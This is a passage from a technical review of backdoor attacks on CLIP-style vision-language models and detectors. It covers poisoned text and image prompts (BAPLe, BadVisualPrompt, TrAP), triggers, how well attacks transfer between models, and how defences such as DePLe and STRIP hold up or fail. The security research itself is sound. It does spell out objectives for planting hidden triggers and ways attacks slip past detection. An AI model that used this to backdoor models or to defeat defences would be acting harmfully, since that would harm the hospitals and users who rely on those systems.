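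None of these tests shows what the poisoned prompt contributes. A MICCAI reviewer asked why the attack beat its rivals, given that no experiment isolated the learned text. Hanif and colleagues answered that their main aim was to show that prompt learning is vulnerable. The prompt-based rivals also learned a poisoned prompt, so BAPLe differs from them in its trigger, and its lead in the table is mostly evidence that optimising the noise helps. To measure the prompt's contribution, the researchers could have optimised the same noise against a prompt trained only on clean images.

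Khan and colleagues examined how the trigger moves images in the encoder's output. Triggered images shifted and formed new groups rather than collapsing into a single cluster. They conclude that defences that look for one tight cluster of image vectors may miss this kind of backdoor.

### Moving a poisoned prompt to another model

A hospital may download a prompt made for one model and use it with another, whose encoders were not trained with that prompt or its trigger noise. For the backdoor to survive, the second model's text encoder must turn the prompt's context vectors into usable class vectors, and the noise must shift the embeddings from its image encoder towards the target class's vector.

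Khan and colleagues took the prompt and trigger from a source model *s* and used them unchanged on a target model *m*. Here "target" means the receiving model, which has nothing to do with the target class. They compared the result with an attack trained directly on the receiving model, using two measures:

$$\text{CAD}=\text{accuracy}_m(P_m)-\text{accuracy}_m(P_s)$$

$$\text{BAD}=\text{success}_m(P_m,\delta_m)-\text{success}_m(P_s,\delta_s)$$

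CAD, the clean accuracy difference, is the accuracy lost by borrowing the prompt. BAD, the backdoor accuracy difference, is the attack success lost by borrowing both the prompt and the trigger. If an attack trained on the receiving model succeeds 100% of the time and BAD is 0.1, the borrowed attack succeeds 90% of the time.

The strongest X-ray transfer was from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, where BAD stayed below 0.1. Attacks trained directly on BioMedCLIP succeed almost every time, so the transferred attacks must have succeeded about 90% of the time or more. The attack became considerably weaker when transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. Between the two tissue models, transfer depended more on the dataset than on the direction. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where BAD was near zero. The paper presents these results as a chart and gives few exact values.

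Khan and colleagues observe that transfer depends on the direction, the dataset and the source model, but they do not explain why. On X-rays, the main reason may be the receiving model. BioMedCLIP is easy to attack in general. A plain patch was enough to backdoor it, while the same method succeeded at most 51% of the time on MedCLIP. Because small patterns affect BioMedCLIP's image vectors so strongly, noise made for a different model may also affect them.

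The DigestPath result needs a more cautious reading because CAD was substantial. The borrowed prompt was clearly worse at the medical task, yet it sent about as many triggered images to the target class as a prompt trained for the model. Some of those images may have been misclassified through ordinary error. Khan and colleagues measure attack success only on images from other classes, so any mistake that puts an image in the target class counts as a success. Such mistakes are more common when there are fewer classes. Running the borrowed prompt on the same images without the trigger would show how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

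The baseline for comparison was also lower on DigestPath, where attacks trained directly on QuiltNet succeeded only 82.0% of the time in the 2026 experiments. A transferred attack could therefore match the baseline and still fail on 18% of images.

Transfer is mostly a convenience for an attacker, because all four models are publicly available and an attacker who knows which one a hospital uses can train a prompt for it directly. Transfer matters when the attacker doesn't know the model, but then a large loss of clean accuracy may lead the hospital to reject the prompt before the trigger appears.

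### How DePLe repairs a prompt

Khan and colleagues also propose a defence, DePLe (Defense via Prompt Learning), which replaces the suspect prompt with a new one trained to differ from it. The defender needs the frozen model, the suspect prompt and a small set of clean labelled images, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

1. The defender combines the suspect prompt with each class name and runs the result through the frozen text encoder. This gives one reference vector per class, and these vectors never change.
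2. The defender starts a new prompt from fresh values and computes its class vectors in the same way.
3. Training measures how well the new prompt classifies the clean images, using the ordinary classification loss.
4. It also measures the average squared distance between the new class vectors and the reference vectors, and rewards a larger distance.

The objective is the first measure minus the second:

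$$\min_{P}\ \mathcal L_{ce}(P)-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\big\lVert g(P',c_i)-g(P,c_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

*P′* is the suspect prompt, *P* the new one, *c<sub>i</sub>* the name of class *i*, *C* the number of classes and *g* the text encoder. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between the old and new vectors is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It can't exceed 4, which stops training from lowering accuracy to increase the distance indefinitely.

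DePLe is based on the idea that the attack placed the suspect prompt's class vectors so that triggered images fall near the target, and that moving away from this arrangement should break the link between trigger and target. Distance alone can't guarantee this, because CLIP picks the class whose vector is closest to the image, and in principle all the class vectors can shift together without changing their order of closeness to the image. Such a shift would satisfy the distance term and leave the backdoor working, so DePLe's success has to be tested by experiment.

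### DePLe against blurring, compression and other filters

Khan and colleagues compared DePLe with four filters that alter each image before it reaches the model. These were Gaussian blur, heavy JPEG compression, feature squeezing (here a light smoothing filter) and pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones. The filters need no training and no labelled images. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for the same 12 combinations of model and dataset.

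| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Range of attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 96.4% | 82.0–100.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 73.6% | 72.0% | 51.8–91.4% |
| JPEG compression | 69.4% | 66.2% | 45.3–88.4% |
| Feature squeezing | 73.7% | 81.0% | 52.2–97.3% |
| Pixel deflection | 47.1% | 64.1% | 31.8–99.8% |
| DePLe | 76.8% | 39.6% | 5.1–66.6% |

DePLe gave the lowest attack success in nine of the 12 settings and was the only defence in the table to raise average clean accuracy. Its best result was for MedCLIP on COVID, where it cut attack success from 99.6% to 5.1%, while no filter got it below 52%. Pixel deflection came closest to DePLe's average attack success, but only because it badly damaged the classifier. On PLIP with Kather, it cut clean accuracy from 87.8% to 25.9%.

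With an average attack success of 39.6%, the prompt is still far from repaired. DePLe did worst on QuiltNet, where attack success remained at 66.6% on Kather and 66.4% on DigestPath. JPEG compression reduced attack success more on both datasets, but it also lowered clean accuracy on Kather by nearly 12 points.

The Kather result also shows that much of the attack on this model survives without the poisoned prompt. The new prompt was trained from fresh values on clean images only, and it classified 96.2% of the clean test images correctly. Ordinary mistakes would put only about 0.5% of images in any given wrong class, but two thirds of triggered images still went to the attacker's target. The noise, perhaps with help from the patch, must be pushing the frozen encoder's image vectors towards the target.

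In other cases, the attack success that remains after the repair is harder to interpret. The repaired BioMedCLIP classifies only 35.9% of clean MIMIC images correctly, so an unknown part of its remaining 42.5% attack success on MIMIC is ordinary error. Khan and colleagues treat attack success as undefined for a clean prompt and report no value. They could have measured it by showing triggered images to a model with a clean prompt, and the result would be the natural baseline for judging any repair.

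### Whether a new prompt from scratch would do as well

To use DePLe, a hospital has to train a new prompt from scratch on labelled images. The experiments use 32 images per class, as many as the attack itself. A hospital that can do this could instead discard the suspect prompt and train an ordinary one on the same images, which is the work it paid someone else to do. DePLe is therefore worth the extra trouble only if keeping the suspect prompt as a reference makes the new one safer or more accurate.

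DePLe's prompt was more accurate than an ordinary clean prompt on the Kather dataset, scoring 94.3% against 90.8% with PLIP and 96.2% against 89.9% with QuiltNet. The gain disappeared when Khan and colleagues removed the distance term and trained on the classification loss alone. They think that pushing the class vectors away from the old ones also separates the new ones better from each other.

The paper doesn't show whether the distance term improves safety, because it doesn't report attack success for a prompt trained without it. If the attack also succeeded on about 40% of triggered images with that prompt, the suspect prompt would be useless as a guide to the backdoor, and a hospital should delete it. If the attack succeeded on 80%, the distance term would account for the drop to 40%. A second control would be to push the new prompt away from a clean prompt. If that worked equally well,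 the benefit would come from moving the class vectors, regardless of what the suspect prompt contained.

The tests also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Khan and colleagues leave attacks designed to survive DePLe for future work.

### The same design in audio

*TrojanWave* (Hanif, Agro and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same method to sound. It trains poisoned text prompts for PENGI, a frozen model that matches audio with text, using 16 recordings per class. It learns two faint triggers together, one added to the sound wave and one that scales parts of its spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is over time. Over 11 datasets, attack success averaged 93.19%, against 88.48% for the best earlier audio attack tested, and clean accuracy fell from 76.20% to 73.42%. Either trigger alone succeeded only about 39% of the time. The paper's defence, a forerunner of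 DePLe, starts from the infected prompt, trains on clean recordings and rewards distance from the original context vectors, whereas DePLe uses the class vectors. The defence cut average attack success to 15.79%, but success was still 70.19% on RAVDESS, a set of emotional speech and song, and 52.63% on a set of surveillance sounds. Clean accuracy was 77.31% with the defence, against 75.73% with longer training on clean data alone. As in the later medical paper, this comparison doesn't include attack success.

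## BadVisualPrompt, SWARM and TrAP: backdoors in prompts on the image side

BadCLIP and BAPLe put their backdoors in text prompts. BadVisualPrompt, an attack by Huang and colleagues, instead uses a learned image border, the pixel prompt described at the start. The attacker is again a company that trains prompts for customers, who add the border to every picture they classify.

### How BadVisualPrompt trains the border

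The attacker takes a random share of the customer's images, usually 5%, and makes a poisoned copy of each. The copy has a small black-and-white patch in the bottom-right corner and the target class as its label. Training then adjusts the border *w*, while the model *M* stays frozen:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{clean}}\mathcal L\big(f(M,w,x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',t)\in D_{poison}}\mathcal L\big(f(M,w,x'),t\big)$$

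Here *f*(*M*, *w*, *x*) is the model's prediction for image *x* with the border added, *x′* is an image with the trigger, and *t* is the target class. The two terms serve the same purposes as in BadCLIP and BAPLe, and λ sets the weight of the attack term. Both terms are averages, so at the default λ of 1 the poisoned images together have as much weight as all the clean ones together, and each poisoned image counts 20 times as much as a clean one.

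Unlike BadCLIP and BAPLe, the basic attack doesn't optimise the trigger. The patch is 2 by 2 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, and it becomes 14 by 14 when the image is enlarged to the model's input size of 224 by 224. The border is 30 pixels wide, so a patch in the corner lies entirely under it. The patch remains part of the input because the border's values are added to the image's rather than replacing them.

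The attack used far more data than BadCLIP, which needed 16 images per class. Huang and colleagues assume that customers supply limited data, but they trained on full training sets. For CIFAR10 that means 50,000 images, 2,500 of which had poisoned copies. The experiments therefore don't show whether the attack works for a customer with only a few labelled images.

### Results on CLIP

Huang and colleagues attacked four models, including the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. These are the CLIP results at 5% poisoning:

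| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean border | Clean accuracy, backdoored border | Attack success, clean border | Attack success, backdoored border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (everyday objects) | 92.94% | 92.95% | 9.93% | 99.99% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.91% | 96.46% | 10.98% | 99.94% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.88% | 90.34% | 20.10% | 100.00% |

The success rates with a clean border provide a baseline, which the BadCLIP and BAPLe papers lack. CIFAR10 has ten classes of equal size, so chance alone would give about 10%, and the patch therefore has practically no effect without the backdoored border. The baseline is probably higher on SVHN because the target, "1", is a common digit in house numbers.

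The backdoor lowers CLIP's accuracy by at most about half a point. BadCLIP's version with a fixed text prompt lost 6.5 points, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show that an image border hides a backdoor better. The difference in the amount of training data alone could explain much of the gap.

One border can also hold several backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained borders so that a patch led to a different class depending on whether it was at the bottom left, bottom centre or bottom right, with 2% poisoning per class. On CLIP, the average success rate was between 98.95% and 99.95%. The lowest average for any model was 78.47%, for a ResNet-50 on EuroSAT, where the attack succeeded only 47.11% of the time for one target class, which had the fewest training images.

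CLIP was usually the easiest of the four models to attack, but attacks on it could fail when the trigger was very small. On EuroSAT, a 2 by 2 black-and-white patch succeeded only 13.80% of the time, while an all-white patch of the same size succeeded 98.65% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white pattern was too complex to learn at that size. The standard 4 by 4 patch for EuroSAT did not have this problem.

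### Why the distance between trigger and border matters

With a learned border, the trigger's position can determine whether the attack works, whereas it makes little difference in an ordinary backdoored classifier. Huang and colleagues tested this by moving a larger patch, 28 pixels wide after enlargement, diagonally inwards from the top-left corner and training a new prompt for each position. They used a ResNet-50 on CIFAR10 and tried three prompt shapes.

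| Prompt shape | Gap between trigger and prompt | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border | None, trigger fully under the border | 54.01% | 100.00% |
| Border | None, trigger slightly under the border | 54.24% | 99.95% |
| Border | 26 pixels | 52.59% | 84.08% |
| Border | 54 pixels | 53.77% | 17.76% |
| Stripe along one edge | 19 pixels | 31.28% | 68.07% |
| Stripe along one edge | 68 pixels | 31.19% | 19.48% |
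| Square in one corner | 18 pixels | 32.78% | 21.64% |
| Square in one corner | 67 pixels | 32.41% | 20.92% |

Attack success hardly depends on the amount of overlap, but it falls from 84.08% to 17.76% as the gap grows from 26 to 54 pixels. Clean accuracy stays about the same. With the square prompt, the attack fails at a gap of only 18 pixels, perhaps because this prompt has fewer trained pixels than the border and lies on only one side of the trigger.

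If the network were linear, its class scores would be weighted sums of the pixel values, and the border would add the same amount to each score whether or not the trigger was present. The border could then help the trigger only by pushing every image towards the target class, which would lower accuracy on clean images. A backdoor that preserves that accuracy therefore depends on the network's nonlinear steps, where the effect of one part of the image can depend on another. For that to happen, the network has to combine signals from the border and the trigger.

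When Huang and colleagues put the trigger in the centre of the image, the attack's success dropped sharply on three of the four models, but CLIP was largely unaffected. This may be because CLIP's vision transformer can exchange information between any two parts of the image in every layer, while a ResNet-50 combines neighbouring pixels in its early layers and distant parts of the image only later. They don't test this explanation. CLIP was the only transformer in the study and also the only model trained on captions, so either difference could be responsible.

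Attempts to make the central trigger work on the ResNet-50 gave results consistent with the simple model. Raising λ made the attack more successful but substantially reduced clean accuracy, as would happen if the border pushed all images towards the target. Enlarging the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, or poisoning 15% of the images, raised the success rate to only about 33%.

Learning the trigger's pattern worked better. Huang and colleagues alternated between updating the border and updating the patch, using the same losses. With a 4 by 4 patch in the centre, the attack success rate reached 61.56% on the ResNet-50, 92.96% and 96.40% on the other two image-only models, and 99.94% on CLIP. Clean accuracy hardly changed. With a clean border, the learned patches still succeeded 17% to 27% of the time on the three image-only models, so part of the gain there came from the trigger itself. On CLIP the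 figure was 9.97%, no better than chance, so the attack there still depended on the backdoored border.

The trigger's position also affects who can use the attack. A patch that must sit in the corner of the frame requires control over the image file or the camera. If it also works in the middle of the picture, as it does on CLIP, an attacker might be able to put it on the object being photographed. Huang and colleagues added all their triggers digitally, so they didn't test this.

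### Do the defences fail?

Huang and colleagues tested seven defences and concluded that all were "either ineffective or impractical", but their own results for CLIP are more encouraging. The table gives the main results on CIFAR10 for the ordinary corner trigger and for the learned trigger in the centre. It omits Neural Cleanse, which was unreliable.

| Defence | Measure | Corner trigger | Learned central trigger |
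|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looks at the border | Borders classified correctly | 100% | 100% |
| STRIP | Triggered images missed | 1.35% | 3.30% |
| STRIP | Clean images rejected | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| SentiNet | Triggered images missed | 35.20% | 99.70% |
| SentiNet | Clean images rejected | 9.10% | 6.50% |
| DAPAS | Attack success afterwards | 4.84% | 53.42% |
| DAPAS | Clean accuracy afterwards | 40.65% | 42.52% |

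#### Inspecting the border

The detector in the first row is a small image classifier with four convolutional layers. It takes a border on a black background as input and classifies it as clean or backdoored. Huang and colleagues had 340 borders of each kind for training and testing. In the harder test, they trained the classifier on backdoors with the trigger at the bottom right and tested it on backdoors with triggers elsewhere, and it made no mistakes. MNTD, an older method that evaluates a model using its outputs on a set of test queries, did almost as well.

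Both methods needed about 60 example borders before their results stabilized. Training one border took about seven hours for CIFAR10, so training 60 one after another on the same hardware would take about 420 hours. Huang and colleagues reasonably object that a customer who could do this wouldn't need to hire anyone to train a border. But a security company or a website that distributes prompts could build one classifier and use it for many customers.

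The tests don't show how well a shared classifier would work. All its examples came from one dataset, one model and one border shape, and the same team made them with the same training method. An attacker could also train a border to pass the check, which nobody tested. The 100% accuracy is therefore good evidence that these backdoors leave visible traces in the border, but weaker evidence that a classifier would recognise another attacker's work.

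#### Checking images as they arrive

STRIP needs no example borders. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed overlaying other pictures on each incoming image and watching how the model's answers change. With a clean image, the answers vary a lot. With a triggered image, the trigger tends to force the same class each time, so the answers vary little. In technical terms, low entropy marks a suspicious image. (The appendix of the BadVisualPrompt paper states this rule the wrong way round.)

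In the CLIP test, STRIP missed only 1.35% of triggered images and wrongly rejected 1.15% of clean ones. The user needs clean images to set the threshold (2,000 in this test) and has to run the model on 100 overlaid versions of each new picture. That is a lot of computation for a busy service, but feasible for someone who classifies a few hundred pictures a day.

Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker can evade STRIP by making the attack weaker. They cite results on the ResNet-50, where the learned central trigger succeeded 61.56% of the time and STRIP missed 87.20% of triggered images. Some of those misses are harmless because the trigger didn't change the answer. But if both figures describe the same kind of images, at least 48.76% of triggered images must have both evaded STRIP and been classified as the target class (61.56 + 87.20 − 100).

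This result doesn't carry over to CLIP. The same kind of trigger nearly always succeeded there, and STRIP missed only 3.30% of triggered images. An attacker could weaken the attack on CLIP too, for example by accepting 60% success, but the paper doesn't test this. The paper's results suggest that STRIP defends CLIP against an attacker who doesn't plan for it.

SentiNet did much worse. It finds the part of an image that most influences the answer, pastes that part onto other images, and checks whether they then get the same answer. On CLIP, it often failed to locate the patch. DAPAS, a network trained to remove perturbations from images, stopped most attacks that used the corner trigger but also cut CLIP's clean accuracy from 92.66% to 40.65%.

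#### Removing the border

Huang and colleagues also tried deleting the border's faintest pixels. On the image-only models, the attack didn't weaken much until more than 70% of the pixels were gone, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed. CLIP can classify everyday objects without a border, so deleting the whole border removes the backdoor and leaves CLIP's accuracy intact.

Dropping the border is a practical remedy mainly on tasks where CLIP already does well without it. In the original border experiments by Bahng and colleagues, CLIP scored 89.0% on CIFAR10 without a border and 94.2% with one. On EuroSAT, the border raised accuracy from 40.0% to 96.4%, and on house numbers CLIP had very low accuracy without it.

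A customer who still needs a border can train a new one. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the basic weakness of prompt backdoors, which stop working once the victim chooses a different visual prompt. Three of its six authors had worked on BadVisualPrompt. *BadBone* puts the backdoor in the model's weights, so it survives when customers train their own borders. The attack gives up prompt backdoors' advantage of leaving those weights unchanged.

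### SWARM: attacks by a hosting provider

All these checks assume that the customer has the prompt that will be used. Customers don't have it when a company hosts the model and they only send it images. The company can then use one prompt during testing and another later, so customers have to trust that the prompt they tested is still in use. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Prompts Are Secure*, demonstrated an attack of this kind, SWARM, on an image-only vision transformer rather than CLIP. With the backdoor active, the attack success rate averaged 97.90% over 17 datasets.

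### TrAP: prompts in both branches of an object detector

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Older detectors recognize only a fixed list of classes. An open-vocabulary detector takes the class names as text, much as CLIP does, so a user can ask for "bus" or "jellyfish" without retraining it. Raj and Arora (2026) attacked two such models, Grounding DINO and GLIP, with TrAP (Trigger-Aware Prompt tuning). They presented the attack at the AI conference AAAI in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*.

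The customer in their scenario has a few hundred annotated pictures and pays someone to adapt Grounding DINO to them. The attacker leaves the detector's weights alone and trains three small components:

- 50 learned tokens in each layer of the image encoder
- four context vectors placed before each class name in the text input
- a context generator like CoCoOp's

Together they have about 0.2 million parameters. BadCLIP's trigger also affected both sides of the model, but its attacker trained only the text side.

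The trigger is a small learned patch in the centre of an object. By default, its height and width are 10% of those of the object's box, so it covers 1% of the box's area. Raj and Arora give the example of a sticker on an ambulance that makes a self-driving car's detector label the ambulance as an ordinary vehicle. Like Huang and colleagues, they added their triggers digitally.

#### The objective

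Grounding DINO's ordinary training loss has two parts: one penalises wrong labels and the other penalises badly placed boxes. TrAP applies this loss to clean pictures with their correct annotations and to triggered pictures with false ones:

$$\mathcal L_{total}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{det}(x,s,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L_{det}(x\oplus\delta,s,y_{target};\theta)\big]$$

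In this formula, θ stands for the add-on's parameters, δ for the patch, *s* for the list of class names, *y* for the correct annotations and *y<sub>target</sub>* for the false ones. Training adjusts θ and δ together, with λ set to 1.

The false annotations determine what the attack does. In a misclassification attack, the attacker puts the patch on every object outside the target class, keeps the boxes and changes their labels to the target class. In a disappearance attack, the attacker puts the patch on objects of the target class and deletes their annotations, so the detector learns to miss those objects.

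#### What counts as success

A classifier gives one answer per picture, so its errors are easy to count, but a detector can miss an object, mislabel it, put the box in the wrong place or produce several boxes at once. Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality as average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more objects of a class with fewer false alarms. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the average of these scores over all classes.

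For misclassification, Raj and Arora measure attack success as the share of triggered objects that the detector labels as the target class with more than 50% confidence, in a box that overlaps sufficiently with the true one. They call an attack successful if this share exceeds 50% and the detector's mAP on clean images is higher than without prompt training.

For disappearance attacks, the success rate is nearly useless because it counts every target object that the detector does not find with more than 50% confidence. If the detector's confidence is always low, the success rate will be high with or without the trigger. On the Vehicles dataset, an attack that used only text prompts had a 100% success rate, but average precision for buses was 78.57 both with and without the trigger, so the trigger had no effect. Raj and Arora therefore require the trigger to cut the target class's average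 precision by at least half, and average precision without the trigger to be higher than it was before prompt training.

#### Misclassification results

The table compares TrAP with attacks that trained prompts on only one side of Grounding DINO. All results are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Test images | Clean mAP, no prompt training | Clean mAP, TrAP | mAP with triggers, TrAP | Success, TrAP | Success, image prompts only | Success, text prompts only |
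|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 250 | 61.5 | 64.87 | 15.17 | 79% | 64% | 8% |
| Aquarium | 127 | 28.3 | 48.03 | 17.33 | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Aerial Drone | 15 | 15.1 | 46.00 | 9.55 | 83% | 63% | 28% |
| Shellfish | 116 | 48.9 | 58.53 | 16.47 | 75% | 45% | 15% |
| Thermal | 41 | 54.2 | 78.17 | 54.97 | 92% | 26% | 33% |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 65.8 | 90.20 | 82.30 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

TrAP meets the criterion on all six datasets, but the Mushrooms result shouldn't count. That dataset has only five test images, and mAP hardly falls when the trigger is present. In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Raj and Arora show a mushroom that the detector mislabels with or without the trigger, and say that every method fails on this dataset. Aerial Drone has only 15 test images, though they contain many objects. The results on Vehicles, Aquarium and Shellfish are the most reliable.

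A detector without prompt training is too weak a baseline for clean mAP, just as plain CLIP is for a backdoored CLIP prompt. The paper doesn't report the mAP of a clean add-on with TrAP's design. On Vehicles, clean text prompts alone reached 66.8 mAP and clean image prompts alone 64.0, so TrAP's 64.87 is at least close to what an honest provider would deliver. The tables also lack a baseline for the trigger, such as how often a clean add-on mislabels objects with patches on them.

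#### Disappearance and invented objects

TrAP meets the disappearance criterion on five datasets. On Vehicles, average precision for buses fell from 83.47 to 6.83 when the buses had the patch. On Aerial Drone, average precision fell only from 39.80 to 35.15, and in the published example the detector missed the cars even without a trigger. Raj and Arora attribute this to overfitting on the small dataset.

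Image prompts alone met the criterion on four datasets, and on Vehicles and Shellfish they hid the target objects slightly better than TrAP did. Training both image and text prompts seems to help more with changing a label than with hiding an object.

In another test on Vehicles, the attacker trained the detector to report a bus wherever the patch appeared, even on empty background. This worked 94.4% of the time with TrAP and 82.4% with image prompts alone.

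#### Why text prompts alone did badly

BadCLIP succeeded by training only the text side, but a text-only attack on Grounding DINO almost always failed. Trigger size may explain much of the difference. BadCLIP's noise covers the whole image, while TrAP's patch covers 1% of one object. The context generator works from a summary of the whole image, which such a small patch may hardly change.

A test with different patch sizes fits this explanation. On Vehicles, text prompts alone succeeded 6% of the time when the patch was 5% of the object's width and height, 13% at 10%, and 43% at 50%. Image prompts alone succeeded 62% of the time even with the smallest patch. The image prompts' learned tokens sit beside the image's own tokens in every layer, where they can respond to a patch before the summary dilutes it.

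How well text prompts work on their own also depends on the detector. They were weak on Grounding DINO, but in the longer version of the paper they succeeded 77% of the time on Vehicles with GLIP, which adds its learned text parameters after the text encoder, not before it. They also cut mAP from 65.7 to 30.6. TrAP was still stronger, succeeding 89% of the time and cutting mAP from 62.2 to 5.8.

The context generator contributed little to TrAP. Without it, misclassification success on Vehicles was 73% and clean mAP was one point lower. In the disappearance attack, removing it cut clean average precision for buses from 81.5 to 70.8, but the attack still worked. In BadCLIP, the generator extended the backdoor to unseen classes. TrAP's tests use the same classes as its training, so they don't establish whether the generator would do the same in a detector.

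#### Shrinking the trigger during training

A small patch gives a weak training signal because few pixels can influence the result, so TrAP starts with a larger one. The patch is 20% of the object's width and height for the first ten passes through the data and 10%, the size used in the tests, for the last five. Moving from easy to hard training like this is called curriculum learning.

On Vehicles, misclassification success was 79% with the schedule and 75% when the patch was small throughout. It was 66% when training used only the larger patch and testing used the smaller one, so the patch should reach its final size before training ends.

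It is less certain that starting large helps. The longer version of the paper reports 75% for what appears to be the same standard attack, which is also the figure without the schedule. A four-point difference is too small to settle the matter when two reports of one method differ by as much. In the disappearance attack, the schedule's benefit was in clean performance, with an average precision of 81.5 compared with 77.4 without it.

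#### Defences for detectors

Raj and Arora tested only defences that a customer can use without retraining, and they describe TrAP as highly robust to them. Their test of blanking out random squares of the image supports this. With half the squares blanked out, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time, while clean mAP fell from 64.9 to 43.9.

Changing the wording of the target class was more effective. The attack on Vehicles made the detector label other objects as "Bus". Its success rate fell from 79% to 71% when the user typed "Buses" instead, to 49% with "Omnibus", and to 4% with "A Bus". The last change lowered clean mAP by only two points. It is hard to call the attack highly robust when adding one word to the class name nearly eliminates its intended result.

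Rewording the class name doesn't make the detector safe, though. With "A Bus", mAP on triggered pictures was still only 29.4, compared with 62.9 on clean ones. The patch no longer produced buses, but it still caused many objects to be missed or mislabelled. The customer also wouldn't know which class name to change, and Raj and Arora don't test rewording all of them at once. They think the prompts had overfitted to the exact word "Bus" and that an attacker could fix this by training with several wordings, which they leave for future work.

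PAD, a method that finds and masks suspicious patches, was also tested, but against a weaker attack that used a checkerboard patch instead of the learned one. The attack's success rate was 48% without PAD and 50% with it, because PAD often masked parts of the object and left the trigger visible.

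## Adapters, low-rank updates and projection layers on a frozen encoder

Prompts change the input to CLIP's encoders, while other add-ons change the image features, either inside the encoder's layers or after the encoder has produced them. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published backdoor attack on CLIP-Adapter, Tip-Adapter or CLIP with low-rank updates, so claims about backdoors in these methods rest more on argument than on measurement. The closest direct measurements come from larger models that pass CLIP's image features to a language model.

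### Four modules and the numbers they train

A *linear classifier* on CLIP features does not use the text encoder. It has one list of weights per class, and it scores a class by multiplying each image feature by its weight, summing the products and adding a constant. Training sets the weights and constants.

CLIP-Adapter keeps the text encoder's class vectors and adjusts the image vector before the comparison. A two-layer network *A* squeezes the image vector *f* into a smaller number of values and expands it again, and the result is mixed with the original:

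$$f' = \alpha A(f) + (1-\alpha) f$$

This is called a residual design because part of the original vector passes through unchanged. Training changes only the two layers of *A*.

*Tip-Adapter* (2021) uses the same architecture but fills it with stored examples instead of training it. The store holds the CLIP features of a few labelled images per class, together with their labels. A new image is compared with every stored one, and each stored image votes for its own class with a weight that grows with the similarity *z*:

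$$\varphi(z)=\exp\big(-\beta(1-z)\big)$$

Tip-Adapter then adds the votes to CLIP's ordinary scores. *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026) used β = 3 for fibre-optic sensor data, which gives a stored image a vote of 0.74 at similarity 0.9 and 0.22 at similarity 0.5. A variant called Tip-Adapter-F also trains the stored features but keeps the labels and both encoders fixed. *Tip-Adapter* (2022) reports that this training took 20 passes through the data on ImageNet, compared with 200 for CoOp and CLIP-Adapter.

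*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, works inside the network. It adds a correction to a frozen weight matrix *W*, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, write as:

$$W' = W + A^{\top}B$$

If *W* is *m* by *n*, then *A* is *r* by *m* and *B* is *r* by *n*. The rank *r* is small, so the correction needs only *r*(*m* + *n*) trained numbers.

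The table gives sizes for a task with ten classes and 16 images per class, using the 512-number features of CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Module | Where it sits | What training changes | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | After the image encoder | Class weights and constants | 5,130 |
| CLIP-Adapter | After the image encoder | Two small layers | 131,072* |
| Tip-Adapter | After the image encoder | Nothing | 0 (81,920 stored) |
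| Tip-Adapter-F | After the image encoder | Stored features | 81,920 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | Inside an encoder | Two thin matrices | 6,144 per 768 by 768 matrix |

*This count assumes a middle layer of 128 values and no bias terms. The adapter figure of 525,500 given earlier fits CLIP's ResNet-50 version, whose features have 1,024 values.*

### What a module after the encoder can respond to

The first three modules receive only the encoder's final image features, so whatever their weights, they cannot respond to a trigger that leaves those features unchanged. The trigger also has to change the features consistently, and the changed features have to differ from those of ordinary images, or the backdoor will misclassify ordinary images too.

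A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how little else is needed. Suppose a classifier separates dogs from cats using two directions in the feature space. The first, *u*, is about 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The second, *v*, is hardly used by clean images and stays between −0.05 and 0.05. The classifier computes

$$s = -4u + wv$$

and answers "cat" when *s* is positive. An honest classifier might have *w* = 0, and the attacker sets *w* = 20. The trigger adds 0.4 to *v*, whatever the picture shows.

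| Image | *u* | *v* | Score with *w* = 0 | Score with *w* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 1.0 | 0.02 | −4.0 (dog) | −3.6 (dog) |
| Clean cat | −1.0 | −0.03 | 4.0 (cat) | 3.4 (cat) |
| Dog with trigger | 1.0 | 0.42 | −4.0 (dog) | 4.4 (cat) |

On clean images, the large weight *w* moves the score by at most 1, which isn't enough to change a clear answer. When the trigger is present, it moves the score by 8. We can therefore learn almost nothing about *w* by testing on clean images, because they have only a small component along the direction that *w* multiplies.

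If the trigger instead added 0.4 to *v* in half the pictures and subtracted 0.4 in the other half, a linear classifier could exploit it in only one half. CLIP-Adapter's network has a nonlinear step between its layers, so it could respond to both large positive and large negative values of *v* while ignoring small ones.

Tip-Adapter without training probably needs a much stronger trigger, because it compares whole feature vectors and can't give one direction extra weight. If an attacker stored a triggered dog under the label "cat", a triggered car might still be closer to the stored cars than to that dog. The untrained version is also easier to check, because a customer with the labelled images can run them through the official encoder and see whether the stored features match. Tip-Adapter-F changes the stored features during training, so a mismatch there is normal.

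### Evidence from prompts

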